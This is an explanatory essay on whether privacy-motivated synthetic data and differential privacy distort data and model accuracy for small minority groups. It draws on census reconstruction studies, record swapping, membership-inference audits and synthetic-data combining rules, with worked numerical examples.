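# Whether privacy-motivated synthetic training data distorts what models learn about minority groups

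## What privacy-motivated synthetic data is, and what distortion means

Synthetic data are artificial records or texts generated to resemble a real dataset and used in its place. Hospitals, statistical agencies and technology companies make them when they can't share the originals for confidentiality reasons, and other people then use them to compute statistics or train models. One worry is that synthetic data may misdescribe minority groups, which here means groups that make up a small share of a dataset, whether or not they are also disadvantaged in society. Examples include patients over ninety and speakers of a regional dialect in a collection of text messages. A model trained on synthetic data may learn these errors, and people who have only the synthetic data can't check for them.

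### From a hospital table to a trained model

Suppose a hospital has a table of 10,000 patients, 400 of whom belong to one minority group. Each row records a patient's age, ethnic group, whether they have diabetes, and whether they came back within thirty days of discharge. The hospital runs a synthesizer, a program that learns from the real rows and writes new ones. A simple synthesizer counts how often values occur together (how many patients over sixty have diabetes, how many people with diabetes return) and draws new rows that roughly follow those counts. The result is a second table with the same columns and 10,000 invented patients. The hospital gives this table to a university, where a student uses it to train a downstream model, which learns from the invented patients to predict which real patients will return.

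In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the diagnoses of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a British research cohort. They then sampled artificial health histories from it and trained a second model on those histories alone. On real participants, the second model reached an average AUC of 0.74, three percentage points below the original. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a person who develops a disease above one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.) This is a good result, but it is an average over diseases and does not show whether the loss was similar for participants of different ethnic backgrounds.

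Privacy is only one reason to create synthetic data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly at Google, also mentions real data that are too few or too expensive to collect. *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Baggio, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who finds that people from deprived areas make up 15 percent of the population but only 0.5 percent of a dataset, and who generates artificial participants to fill the gap. For *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, researchers who had 66,000 real chest X-rays generated 565,000 artificial ones to make their models' accuracy higher and more even. In such projects the researchers still have the real data, so they can compare the artificial records with them and discard the bad ones. A hospital that synthesizes data for privacy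 wants to keep the real table out of circulation. Its artificial records replace the real ones, so the people who use them have no real data with which to correct errors about those 400 patients.

Synthetic data made to protect privacy are not necessarily private. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception", because generative models can memorize training records and reproduce them almost exactly. Schaessens Coleman (2026), in *Synthetic Doesn’t Mean Private*, raised the same doubt about artificial genomes. Shmatko and colleagues checked their artificial histories and found that they were no closer to the training participants' histories than the histories of people held out of training were. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one dataset and does not guarantee privacy.

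### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is such a guarantee. It requires that a released result be almost as likely if any one person's data were removed. In symbols, a procedure A satisfies it when

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here D is the real table, and D′ is the same table with one record added or removed. A is the randomized procedure that turns a table into a release, in this case the synthesizer. S is any set of possible releases, such as all synthetic tables that contain a 93-year-old with diabetes. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of tables, including when D and D′ are swapped.

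The privacy budget, ε, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose a telltale output would appear 1 percent of the time without a certain patient in the table. With that patient included and ε = 1, it may appear at most 2.7 percent of the time (leaving δ aside). At ε = 10 the bound exceeds 100 percent and rules out almost nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless report that practitioners consider values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. Practitioners accept such loose bounds because the inequality covers the worst case, in which an attacker already knows every other record, and real attackers usually know much less.

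The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding the strict bound. Analysts usually set it below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. One common choice, 1/n^1.1, gives about 0.00004 for the hospital's 10,000 patients.

To meet the guarantee, a synthesizer adds random noise to what it learns from the data, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient with five admissions fills five rows, a procedure that hides any single row may still expose the patient. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise protecting everything a person contributed wherever possible, and they warn against comparing ε values that are based on different units. NIST, the US standards institute, finalized guidelines in March 2025 to help organizations evaluate claims about such guarantees.

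Private synthetic data is appealing largely because further computation on a differentially private result does not weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that it does not go back to the real data. This is called invariance to post-processing. (Statistical agencies use "post-processing" more narrowly, for adjustments that make noisy results look valid, such as removing negative counts, and the rule covers these too.) So the university can train a hundred models on the hospital's synthetic table, or pass it on, and the original guarantee still holds. The alternative, training each model on the real data with a private method, protects only that model and takes a lot of computation. But a synthetic table that anyone may use for anything has to be accurate for purposes that nobody foresaw when the hospital allocated its privacy budget, and Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the harder task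 in general.

### Where such data are in use

The first synthetic data of this kind was tabular, and it is now widely used in health research. According to *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, American and European privacy law often means that researchers must make complicated legal arrangements and then work on a hospital's own computers to use its data, which slows model development. Synthetic tables can avoid these delays. Health Data Insight's *synthetic data demonstrates major benefits for cancer research* describes how researchers run preliminary analyses on Simulacrum, a public synthetic version of England's national cancer data. A Canadian project, described in Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada*, aims to connect hospitals across the country with such data. Outside medicine, the *SDRN Final Report* (2026)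 from America's DataHub compares methods of noise infusion, which protects data by changing it randomly, for a US government survey of people with doctorates.

Privacy-motivated synthetic data has been used for text more recently. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) describes two main methods. The first fine-tunes a language model on private texts with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise, and then samples from the model. The second repeatedly refines candidate texts from a public model, using feedback computed from the private texts.

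Google trains models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, on synthetic text, and *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) explains that much of this text involves no user data. Engineers ask a public language model to imagine, say, a person messaging family on a phone. Pre-training a small model on such text improved its next-word accuracy by 22.8 percent relative to pre-training on web text. Google also uses user data indirectly when it fine-tunes its proofreading model. Small models trained on users' typing with differential privacy help score the synthetic examples, and those that look more typical of real typing count for more in the fine-tuning.

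It is unclear how much a model can learn from private synthetic text. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts that no existing model could know, some about invented creatures and some from recent news. Its main tests used only facts that appeared in roughly two hundred records or more. Models learned a substantial part of this knowledge from ordinary synthetic text, but generally did not from text produced by the leading differentially private methods, even at ε = 100. This failure affects everyone, so it does not by itself show that minority groups fare worse. But it does mean that information must appear in a worryingly large number of records to survive.

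### Three kinds of distortion

The claim that synthetic data "distorts" a minority group can mean different things. In the simplest case, the group's share of the data changes. The hospital's real table has 400 minority patients in 10,000, or 4 percent. If the synthetic table has 250 in 10,000, the group's share falls to 2.5 percent, and anyone who uses that table to plan interpreters or clinics for the group will plan too few.

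A group's share of the records can also be exactly right while the patterns inside the group are wrong. Suppose 30 percent of the minority patients have diabetes and 10 percent of everyone else, which makes 10.8 percent overall. A synthesizer that records the overall diabetes rate and the size of each group, but not the rate within each group, will give every group a rate of 10.8 percent. The overall rate stays correct and the majority's rises by less than one point, but the minority's falls by almost two thirds, from 120 patients to about 43. This is a loss of group fidelity, the closeness of one group's synthetic records to its real ones.

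Finally, a downstream model may lose more accuracy on one group than on others. Suppose the student's model is right for 80 percent of majority patients and 76 percent of minority patients when trained on the real table, but for 79 and 68 percent when trained on the synthetic one. Accuracy drops by eight points for the minority but only one for the majority. Overall accuracy falls from about 79.8 to 78.6 percent, and a hospital that looks only at that figure will probably be satisfied. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, an article on medical simulations, cites a 2025 benchmark in which synthesizers of similar overall usefulness differed markedly in their effect on subgroups.

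These distortions often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A group can shrink and still leave enough rows for a model to learn from. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that a badly reproduced attribute may do little harm to a model's predictions if it is unrelated to the outcome, yet make the records look unrealistic or even prejudiced to a human reader. A medical school that teaches from synthetic patients has reason to care about that, however accurate the model's predictions are.

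### Disparate impact as a difference between losses

Andrey and colleagues define disparate impact by comparing how much usefulness is lost for each group when synthetic data replace real data. A synthesizer has no disparate impact if these losses are the same for all groups, within a chosen tolerance.

In symbols, let D be the real data and Z the synthetic data. Let f be whatever the analyst does with a dataset, such as training a classifier, and u the score that measures the result, such as accuracy. T(k) stands for real test records from group k. (The paper has other letters; these avoid a clash with D′ above.) The loss for group k is

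L(k) = u(f(D), T(k)) − u(f(Z), T(k))

and the synthesizer has no disparate impact, at tolerance τ, when

|L(k) − L(s)| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s.

In the hospital example the losses are 8 points and 1 point, a difference of 7, so the synthesizer fails at any tolerance below 7 points. Strict fairness means a tolerance of zero (τ = 0). Andrey and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance and score to the people who know the application.

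An analyst can also apply the definition without a downstream model by letting u be a distance between each group's synthetic records and its real ones. The definition then tests group fidelity. The two versions can give different results. In experiments on US survey data, Andrey and colleagues found that every synthesizer reproduced Black people's records less faithfully than white people's, while the losses of trained classifiers followed a less regular order.

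The definition misses some problems. The distance version compares records within each group, so a synthesizer could halve a group's share of the data and still pass. Group shares therefore need a separate check. The definition also counts only differences between groups' losses, so a synthesizer that ruins the data equally for every group passes too.

### Unfair data and debiased data

The comparison is with the real data, so it excludes unfairness that was already there. In the hospital example, the model trained on real records already did worse for minority patients, at 76 percent against 80. If training on synthetic data lowered both figures by one point, the four-point gap would remain and the disparate impact of synthesis would be zero. Likewise, a synthesizer that faithfully reproduced Baggio's dataset would keep people from deprived areas at 0.5 percent and would introduce no distortion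 in this sense.

UK Biobank participants are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. Shmatko and colleagues show that Delphi-2M reproduces features of the cohort's records, including some that reflect only how the data were collected. For example, septicaemia diagnoses come mostly from hospital records, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with other hospital data as for people without it. Baggio argues that synthesizers may amplify inherited biases as well as copy them. This is plausible, but Baggio reasons from how such models work rather than from measurements, and concedes that their opacity makes amplification equally hard to confirm or rule out.

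In debiasing, by contrast, the developer wants the synthetic data to differ from the real data, for example by weakening a link between ethnic group and specialist referral that reflects past discrimination. *SAFES* (2024) combines differentially private synthesis with a debiasing step, so that classifiers trained on the output treat groups more equally. Measured against the original records, such a table would be deliberately distorted. Whether the distortion is an improvement depends on which link it weakens. Removing the effect of discriminatory referrals may help minority patients, but evening out the diabetes rates in the hospital table would hide an illness that they really have.

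Privacy noise is only one source of the loss that remains once inherited bias and debiasing are set aside. Andrey and colleagues also trace unequal losses to synthesizers that are too simple to capture one group's patterns, and to groups with too few records to estimate those patterns well. To isolate the effect of the noise, an analyst needs a third model, trained on the output of the same synthesizer with its privacy protection switched off. If minority accuracy in the hospital example falls from 76 to 71 percent without the noise, and to 68 percent with it, the noise accounts for three of the eight percentage points lost. The other five come from synthesis itself, though the hospital synthesized data only because it could not share the real table.

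## Why small groups are both more exposed and harder to protect

In the hospital example, privacy noise lowered accuracy for minority patients by three points. These patients also need protection most, because rare combinations of attributes identify people. The hospital's table contains no names, but sorting it by sex and by eighty single years of age gives 160 combinations. If patients were spread evenly, each combination would hold 60 majority patients but only two or three minority patients. Real ages are not evenly spread, so some combinations would hold exactly one minority patient. A neighbour who knows that patient's age, sex and background could find the row and learn whether the patient has diabetes.

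### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

Statistical agencies long assumed that tables of counts were safer to publish than individual records. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for the US Census Bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It had swapped some households' locations before making the tables.

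One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had sixteen residents, twelve Black and four White. One table lists only one man aged 67 to 69, and another lists only one White man of that age, so they must be the same person. Anyone who knows his name, address, sex and age can work out how he answered the race question. Abowd and colleagues did this for the whole country by treating each published count as an equation and using software to find records that satisfied all of them. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records, with ages grouped into ranges, fits the tables. An attacker can therefore be certain that they have copied the Census Bureau's internal file for those blocks, apart from any changes made by swapping.

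The team then simulated an attacker who knows everyone's name, address, sex and age and uses the reconstructed records to infer their race and ethnicity.

| Method of inference | Correct, all people matched | Correct, people unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's make-up | 66.3% | 20.2% |

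Overall, the attack barely outperforms a simple guess. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) had criticised the Bureau in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* for never comparing its early results with random guessing, and the middle column supports their criticism.

The right-hand column covers people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, who are the only resident of their sex and age group, and who live in an exactly reconstructed block. These 3.4 million people made up a little over 1 percent of the people in the study. The attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 95 percent of those. Swapping had presumably hidden most of the others. Commercial data from the period, which were often inaccurate, produced far fewer matches, but the same share of them were correct.

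Abowd and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the census form. For someone unlike the neighbours, the information comes only from that person's own answers. Exposure therefore depends on who lives nearby as much as on national numbers, and the exposed man in the Alabama block was White.

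The harm this does is less clear, because neighbours often know a person's race already. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method might reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not test it on such facts. The attack is feasible, but Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) note in *Escalation of Commitment* that there is no documented case of anyone reidentifying a real person from published census tables. When Abowd's team applied the noise-based method of the 2020 census to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the exposed group fell to 22 percent, about as good as proportional guessing. The Bureau can no longer use that method, because the Commerce Department banned noise infusion in June 2026 (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026).

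### Equal noise, unequal error

The standard way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which gives a value x the probability density

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

Adding or removing one person changes the count by one. This changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit set by the guarantee. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε regardless of the group's size, because one person changes a count of 20 by as much as a count of 20,000.

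At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14 people. That is 71 percent of a group of 20 but 0.07 percent of a group of 20,000, so the relative error is a thousand times larger for the smaller group. The published count for the group of 20 has a 7 percent chance of being below zero. A group needs about 280 members for the standard deviation to be 5 percent of its size.

A synthesizer that divides a total privacy budget of 1 equally among ten tables measures each at an ε of 0.1, a setting that may look unusually strict on its own. Of the hospital's 400 minority patients, 120 have diabetes, and the typical error in this count at that setting is 12 percent. If six of the 120 are over eighty, the typical error in their number is more than twice the number itself. A small group's total can therefore be accurate while the patterns within the group are unreliable.

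Raising ε to 1 cuts all these errors to a tenth, but the ratio between small and large groups stays the same. Reducing the noise for the small group would weaken protection for its members, who are the people the reconstruction attack exposed.

### When accuracy depends on a single example

Noise on counts is one mechanism, and a cleverer one might do better. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to think that part of the cost is unavoidable. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples. A classifier has memorized an example to the degree that it needs that example to get its label right:

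memorization = P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

Suppose one of the hospital's 10,000 patients has an unusual blood disorder and was readmitted within thirty days. If the disorder affects about one patient in 10,000, more such patients will come, and a model that memorizes this case will predict better for them. If it affects one in ten million, memorizing the case is useless. The training data contains a single row either way, so the learner has no way to distinguish the two situations. To predict well for disorders of the first kind, it also has to memorize cases of the second kind, which don't improve its predictions. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) builds on the same difficulty.

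The loss is large if rare cases together make up much of the data. Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible subpopulations, where the frequency of each subpopulation is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit them is about seven percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner.

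Differential privacy limits memorization. With ten equally likely labels, a model that has never seen a subpopulation guesses correctly 10 percent of the time. After training on one example from that subpopulation, a differentially private model can be right at most e^ε times as often (ignoring δ), or 27 percent of the time at ε = 1. The same limit applies to any model trained on private synthetic data, because the privacy guarantee also covers that model.

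Feldman then compares two groups, each made up of 5,000 subpopulations, with 50,000 examples from the larger group and 10,000 from the smaller. At ε of about 1.8, privacy adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Even without privacy, the best possible learner errs on 1.8 percent of the larger group and 11.3 percent of the smaller. In this example, scarcity of data therefore accounts for 9.5 points of the gap between the groups, and privacy for two. The number of subpopulations in a group also matters. Privacy adds 3.1 points of error for a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations, almost as much as for the group with 10,000 examples.

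*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists three assumptions that have to hold: rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of the data, the learner can't tell their members from noise, and few labels are wrong. Feldman also assumes that the rest of the data don't reveal a rare subpopulation's label, and that learning one example improves predictions for others like it. The last assumption often fails for individual records. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that many memorized examples have no significant effect on any test case.

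The argument does not apply to every minority group. If age and earlier admissions predict return in the same way for all patients, a model can learn the pattern from the majority and apply it to the minority. A group that makes up 1 percent of fifty million records has half a million members, and most of its common patterns will appear many times. The limit loosens quickly with repetition, because ℓ examples of the same kind raise the factor from e^ε to e^(ℓε). With ten labels and ε = 0.1, the limit disappears once a subpopulation has 24 examples. With two equally likely labels, such as return or no return, one example is enough to remove it at any ε above 0.69.

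Feldman's bound often rules out very little at the looser values of ε that practitioners accept. Liu and colleagues still found failures at ε = 100, which shows that current methods lose far more than the bound requires. Better methods could in principle recover much of that loss.

### Are unusual records well protected?

If privacy methods distort data about small groups more, they should at least protect those groups. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an attacker can tell from a synthetic release whether a particular text was in the private data. The study used four collections: hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and European Union legislation. Three methods generated the synthetic text, either without differential privacy or with ε set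 to 4, 2, 1 or 0.5.

For each setting, the team made 100 releases, some from data with a target text and some from data without it. The targets were outliers (texts unlike the rest of the collection), texts with rare labels (such as discharge summaries listing at least eight conditions), or random texts, which served as a control. The attacker had 32 ways to measure how closely a release resembled the target. The team reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a text in the data scores higher than one that was not.

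Without differential privacy, a language model fine-tuned on the private texts exposed outliers. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 in three of the four collections and identified 34 to 61 percent of the texts that were in the data, while wrongly flagging at most 5 percent of the others. With differential privacy, the best AUC was at most 0.65. Even that figure probably overstates the risk, because Sun and colleagues picked the most successful of 32 measures after seeing the results. An attack that chose and combined its measures in advance typically scored between 0.44 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

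Privacy protection seemed to help ordinary texts more than unusual ones. Without it, outliers were no easier to detect than random texts in two of the three collections. At ε = 4 they were easier to detect in all three, but the differences were small (for example, 0.59 against 0.53 for the side-effect posts), and the error margins leave out the uncertainty from choosing the texts. A stricter test on the side-effect posts pooled outliers and random texts and scored both against the same non-members. The outliers' AUC was 0.127 higher (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.24). At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, however, the attacker found only 7 percent of the outliers and 3 percent of the random texts, a difference that could be due to chance.

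Sun and colleagues also report that a tenth of the records accounted for about 40 percent of the remaining leakage, but noise alone could produce that concentration. If the scores were only bell-shaped noise around zero, the top tenth would account for about 44 percent of the positive total. The paper's baseline of 10 percent, which assumes perfectly even leakage, is therefore the wrong comparison for such noisy scores. The records in the top tenth also changed from one release to the next, as they would if chance had put them there.

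Differential privacy protected unusual texts well in these tests, though probably less well than ordinary ones. The formal guarantee is the same for both, but it is so loose that at ε = 4 an attacker could find 98 percent of members at a 5 percent false alarm rate without violating it. The difference in protection is well within that limit. The unusual texts were not chosen by the writer's ethnicity or language. An odd post by a majority patient could be an outlier, and a minority group with hundreds of similar posts might contribute no outliers.

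### Trust, participation and the cost in accuracy

Some minorities have more to lose from exposure. Capital & Main, a California news outlet, reports that officials used 1940 census data to surveil people of Japanese ancestry and send them to internment camps. The worry is also current. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Census Bureau was testing a citizenship question in August 2026 while the administration circulated a proposal to leave many noncitizens out of the count. People who fear their answers will be used against them may refuse to respond, and if a group's members refuse, the group disappears from the data. On this view, minorities gain most from privacy protection, even if it makes their figures less accurate.

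The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Barriers, Attitudes, and Motivators Study Survey Report* describes a national survey that about 17,500 people answered in early 2018. According to the bureau's *CBAMS FAQs*, about a quarter of respondents worried about the confidentiality of their census answers, and racial and ethnic minorities worried significantly more than non-Hispanic White people. About a quarter also feared that someone would use their answers against them. Asian respondents, people born abroad and householders not proficient in English were the most concerned.

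The evidence that fear keeps people from answering is weaker. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Evaluation* found no strong link between privacy concerns and how people chose to respond. It did find that people who waited for a census worker to visit viewed the census differently from those who responded on their own. The effect could be larger among people who avoided the count entirely, but they are hard to survey.

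Noise is also unlikely to reassure them. The U.S. Census Bureau (2019) concluded from its research that information about its data protection policies "will not alone mitigate concerns" and that trusted voices in the community might help more. This makes sense if people distrust the government itself. Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from published data, but the agency still holds the original forms, and only law and institutional restraint prevent their misuse. Differential privacy also does not hide where a large community lives, since noise of 14 people barely changes a count of 20,000.

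Whether adding noise to protect privacy is worthwhile depends on the size of the group and how the figures are used. For a group of 20,000 at ε = 0.1, the noise distorts the count about as much as 14 refusals would. If the protection persuades 1 percent of the group to take part, the count gains 200 people. In a group of 20, the protection would have to persuade most members to take part to make up for the same noise.

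The comparison changes when an analyst adds up many small groups. Across a thousand neighbourhoods with 20 members each, independent noise partly cancels, leaving a typical error of about 450 people in 20,000, or 2.2 percent. Refusals don't cancel, so if 5 percent of members stay away, the total is short by a thousand people. A minority group may therefore gain from noisy protection if it cares mainly about political representation or regional funding, but it loses when a town needs to know how many of the group's children live near a particular school.

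The participation argument is therefore strongest for large totals, but even there nobody has shown how many people answer because of formal privacy protection. An agency could instead give small groups a larger ε, which Feldman raises as an option when the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. But this would add the least noise to the records that Abowd and colleagues found easiest to expose.

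## Swapped and model-generated records in official statistics

In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the US Census Bureau protected privacy by swapping attributes, usually location, between the records of different households before making its tables. It swapped the records of people who stood out from their neighbours more often than other people's. The Bureau kept the procedure secret, but in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) pieced together a likely version from the Bureau's publications, court documents and interviews with its staff.

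### How swapping works

Suppose a block has thirty households, and the only Black household consists of two adults and two children. The Bureau gives every household a chance of being selected for swapping, with higher chances for those that are more unusual locally. No other household on the block has this combination of race and size, so the family's chance is high. If the family is selected, the Bureau looks for a household in another neighbourhood, preferably a nearby one, with the same number of people and the same number of adults. It then swaps the two households' locations.

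If the partner household is White, the published tables show no Black residents on the family's block and four more on the partner's block than live there. The totals of residents and adults stay correct for both blocks, as does the state's number of Black residents. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* describes a real case from 2010, in which the Bureau swapped the data of a White couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household.

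The share of households that the Bureau swapped is also secret. Ballesteros and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 to 4 percent, and they tested rates of 2 and 10 percent. In their simulation of Alabama at the 10 percent rate, White people made up 69 percent of the population but only 39 percent of the people selected for swapping, so everyone else was about three and a half times as likely as White people to be selected.

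### Where the errors fall

Even swapping that ignores race distorts some places more than others. Christ, Radway and Bellovin, in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, proved this for a simple version that replaces each record, with probability κ, by a random record from the whole population. Let α be a group's share of a local area and β its share of the whole population. After swapping, the expected local share is

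(1 − κ)α + κβ

so the expected shift has size |κ(β − α)|. It grows with the swap rate and with the difference between the area and the population as a whole.

If a neighbourhood of 1,000 people includes 400 from a group that makes up 6 percent of the state, a swap rate of 10 percent lowers the group's expected count there from 400 to 366. If another neighbourhood of 1,000 has only ten members of the group, the same swap rate raises its expected count to 15. Swapping thus makes a minority group look smaller where it is concentrated and larger where it is scarce.

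Christ and colleagues call this quantity the expected error, but their proof derives only the average shift, which excludes random error. If the group makes up 6 percent of both the neighbourhood and the state, the average shift is zero. The published count of 60 will still typically be off by about three people, because the number of members who leave rarely equals the number who arrive. In an area of 100 people with six group members, the typical error is about one person, or 17 percent of the group.

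Choosing unusual households for swapping adds to the harm in small places. Christ and colleagues proved that the chance of finding any fixed number of unique records falls exponentially as an area's population grows. A method that swaps unique records first will therefore alter a larger share of the records in a small community than in a large one.

### Swapping compared with differential privacy

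To measure these effects, Christ and colleagues built artificial populations of 600 to 1,500 people, modelled on neighbourhoods in nine US counties. They swapped records in these populations, starting with the unique ones, with records from an artificial state sample. For comparison, they added differentially private noise to the count for every combination of age group, Hispanic origin, race and household size, with ε between 2 and 10.

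Swapping produced larger errors in diverse neighbourhoods than in homogeneous ones, while adding noise produced similar errors in both. In diverse Cibola County, New Mexico, several minority groups lost at least a quarter of their members at any swap rate above 20 percent. With noise, almost no minority groups lost that many once ε reached about 5.5.

Swapping also left minority members more exposed. The team simulated an attacker who matches swapped records to an outside list by age, race and household size. In the neighbourhood modelled on Alameda County, California, the attacker identified minority members nearly five times as often as residents in general. In a neighbourhood in Washington County, Vermont, 38 of 1,090 residents belonged to minorities. Without swapping, the attacker could identify 30 to 80 percent of them, depending on how finely the data grouped ages, but at most about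 4 percent of all residents.

Christ and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is about as accurate as swapping, or more accurate, when both give acceptable protection. That conclusion depends on a high swap rate. In Alameda County they considered protection acceptable only above 20 percent, whereas the Bureau probably swapped 2 to 4 percent, which would distort the tables less and protect people less. They also did not establish which swap rate and which ε protect people equally, because the attack needs individual records and the noisy output consisted only of counts. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2023) proved in *Can Swapping be Differentially Private?* that their version of swapping is differentially private if the statistics it leaves unchanged are taken as given, but the Bureau's procedure had no such guarantee.

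The simulations by Ballesteros and colleagues are closer to census practice, because they swap whole households and give priority to nearby partners. They cover five states and use artificial households that match the published 2010 tables. For Alabama's counties, swapping at 2 percent produced smaller relative errors than a simplified version of the 2020 method, and swapping at 10 percent produced similar ones. Errors were larger in absolute numbers for large racial groups, but generally larger relative to group size for small ones.

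In rural counties, even 2 percent swapping produced relative errors for small racial groups at least as large as those of the method the Census Bureau used in 2020. This comparison is rough, because the team measured the 2020 method against published 2010 counts, which the Bureau had already swapped. Many critics of differential privacy have used the same baseline and so attributed some of swapping's errors to the new method.

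Swapping and noise can also bias an analysis in opposite directions. Courts that apply the Voting Rights Act need to know how differently racial groups vote, and analysts often estimate this by fitting a line to precincts' racial mix and vote shares. Suppose an all-Black precinct gives a candidate 90 percent of its votes and an all-White precinct gives 10 percent, in a state that is 27 percent Black. If swapping moves each precinct's recorded racial mix a tenth of the way towards the state's, the precincts appear to be 93 and 3 percent Black. A line through these points implies that 96 percent of Black voters and 8 percent of White voters support the candidate, so voting looks more polarized than it is.

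Ballesteros and colleagues found this effect with votes from Alabama's 2018 election for lieutenant governor. Random noise instead flattened the line, making voting look less polarized. Giving populous precincts more weight almost removed the effect of noise, but not the effect of swapping. The team used an unusually strong noise setting to make the effect visible, so the test compares the directions of the two biases, not their sizes.

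### Rubin's and Little's proposals

Swapped records still describe real households, though in the wrong places. In 1993 the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little each proposed releasing values drawn from a statistical model instead. Rubin suggested treating everyone outside a survey as missing data. The agency would fit a model to the survey responses, use it to fill in the rest of the population, and release samples from the result. Little proposed keeping the real records but replacing the values that were sensitive or could identify someone.

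Statisticians now call these approaches full and partial synthesis. The Census Bureau used partial synthesis in the 2010 census for people in group quarters, such as prisons and student residences.

A model's draws are random, so a second run of the same synthesizer gives a different table. Rubin had earlier developed multiple imputation, a way of handling survey questions that people leave blank, in which analysts fill the gaps several times and compare the results. The same idea works for synthetic data. The agency releases m copies, and an analyst runs the same calculation on each one. Copy i gives an estimate qᵢ and an ordinary estimate of its variance, uᵢ. The combined estimate is the average:

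q̄ = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m

Let ū be the average of the uᵢ, and let b measure how much the estimates differ between copies:

b = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² / (m − 1)

For partial synthesis, the variance of the combined estimate is

T = ū + b/m

The first term is the uncertainty the real survey would have had, and the second comes from the synthesizer's random draws. Rubin's full synthesis needs a different formula, T = (1 + 1/m)b − ū, because each copy is a new sample from an invented population. This means b already includes sampling error, which the formula subtracts as ū.

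Suppose four partially synthetic copies yield estimates of 4.6, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 units of income for the return to a year of education, each with a variance of 0.04. The combined estimate is their mean, 4.9. The variance between the four estimates is 0.067, so the total variance T is 0.04 + 0.067/4 = 0.057, and the standard error is 0.24.

An analyst with only one copy would report a standard error of 0.20, the square root of 0.04. The correct standard error for a single copy is 0.33, because the variance is 0.04 plus all of b. The analyst's 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true value only about 77 percent of the time. For a group with a ninth as many records, both parts of the variance are about nine times as large, so the reported and correct standard errors are each about three times as large.

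### When the synthesizer leaves out a group difference

The combining rules assume that the synthesizer's model is right. Suppose that each extra year of education raises income by 5 units for the majority, which is 90 percent of the population, and by 2 units for the minority. The agency's synthesizer predicts income from education and group membership with this equation:

income = a + c · group + r · education

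The term c lets the two groups have different average incomes, but there is only one return to education, r. To let the return differ, the equation would need a further term, an interaction between group and education. If education is spread alike in both groups, the best-fitting value of r is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

The synthetic records therefore show a return of about 4.7 units per year of education for everyone, which is 6 percent too low for the majority and 135 percent too high for the minority. Four more years of education raise a minority member's income by 8 units, but a model trained on the synthetic data would predict a gain of about 18.8.

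The equation added no privacy noise to any count or estimate, so the error comes from averaging. The two groups differ by 3 units, and the synthesizer used their average, which is closer to the larger group's value. The error is therefore 2.7 units for the minority and 0.3 for the majority. If the minority were 1 percent of the population, its error would be 99 times the majority's.

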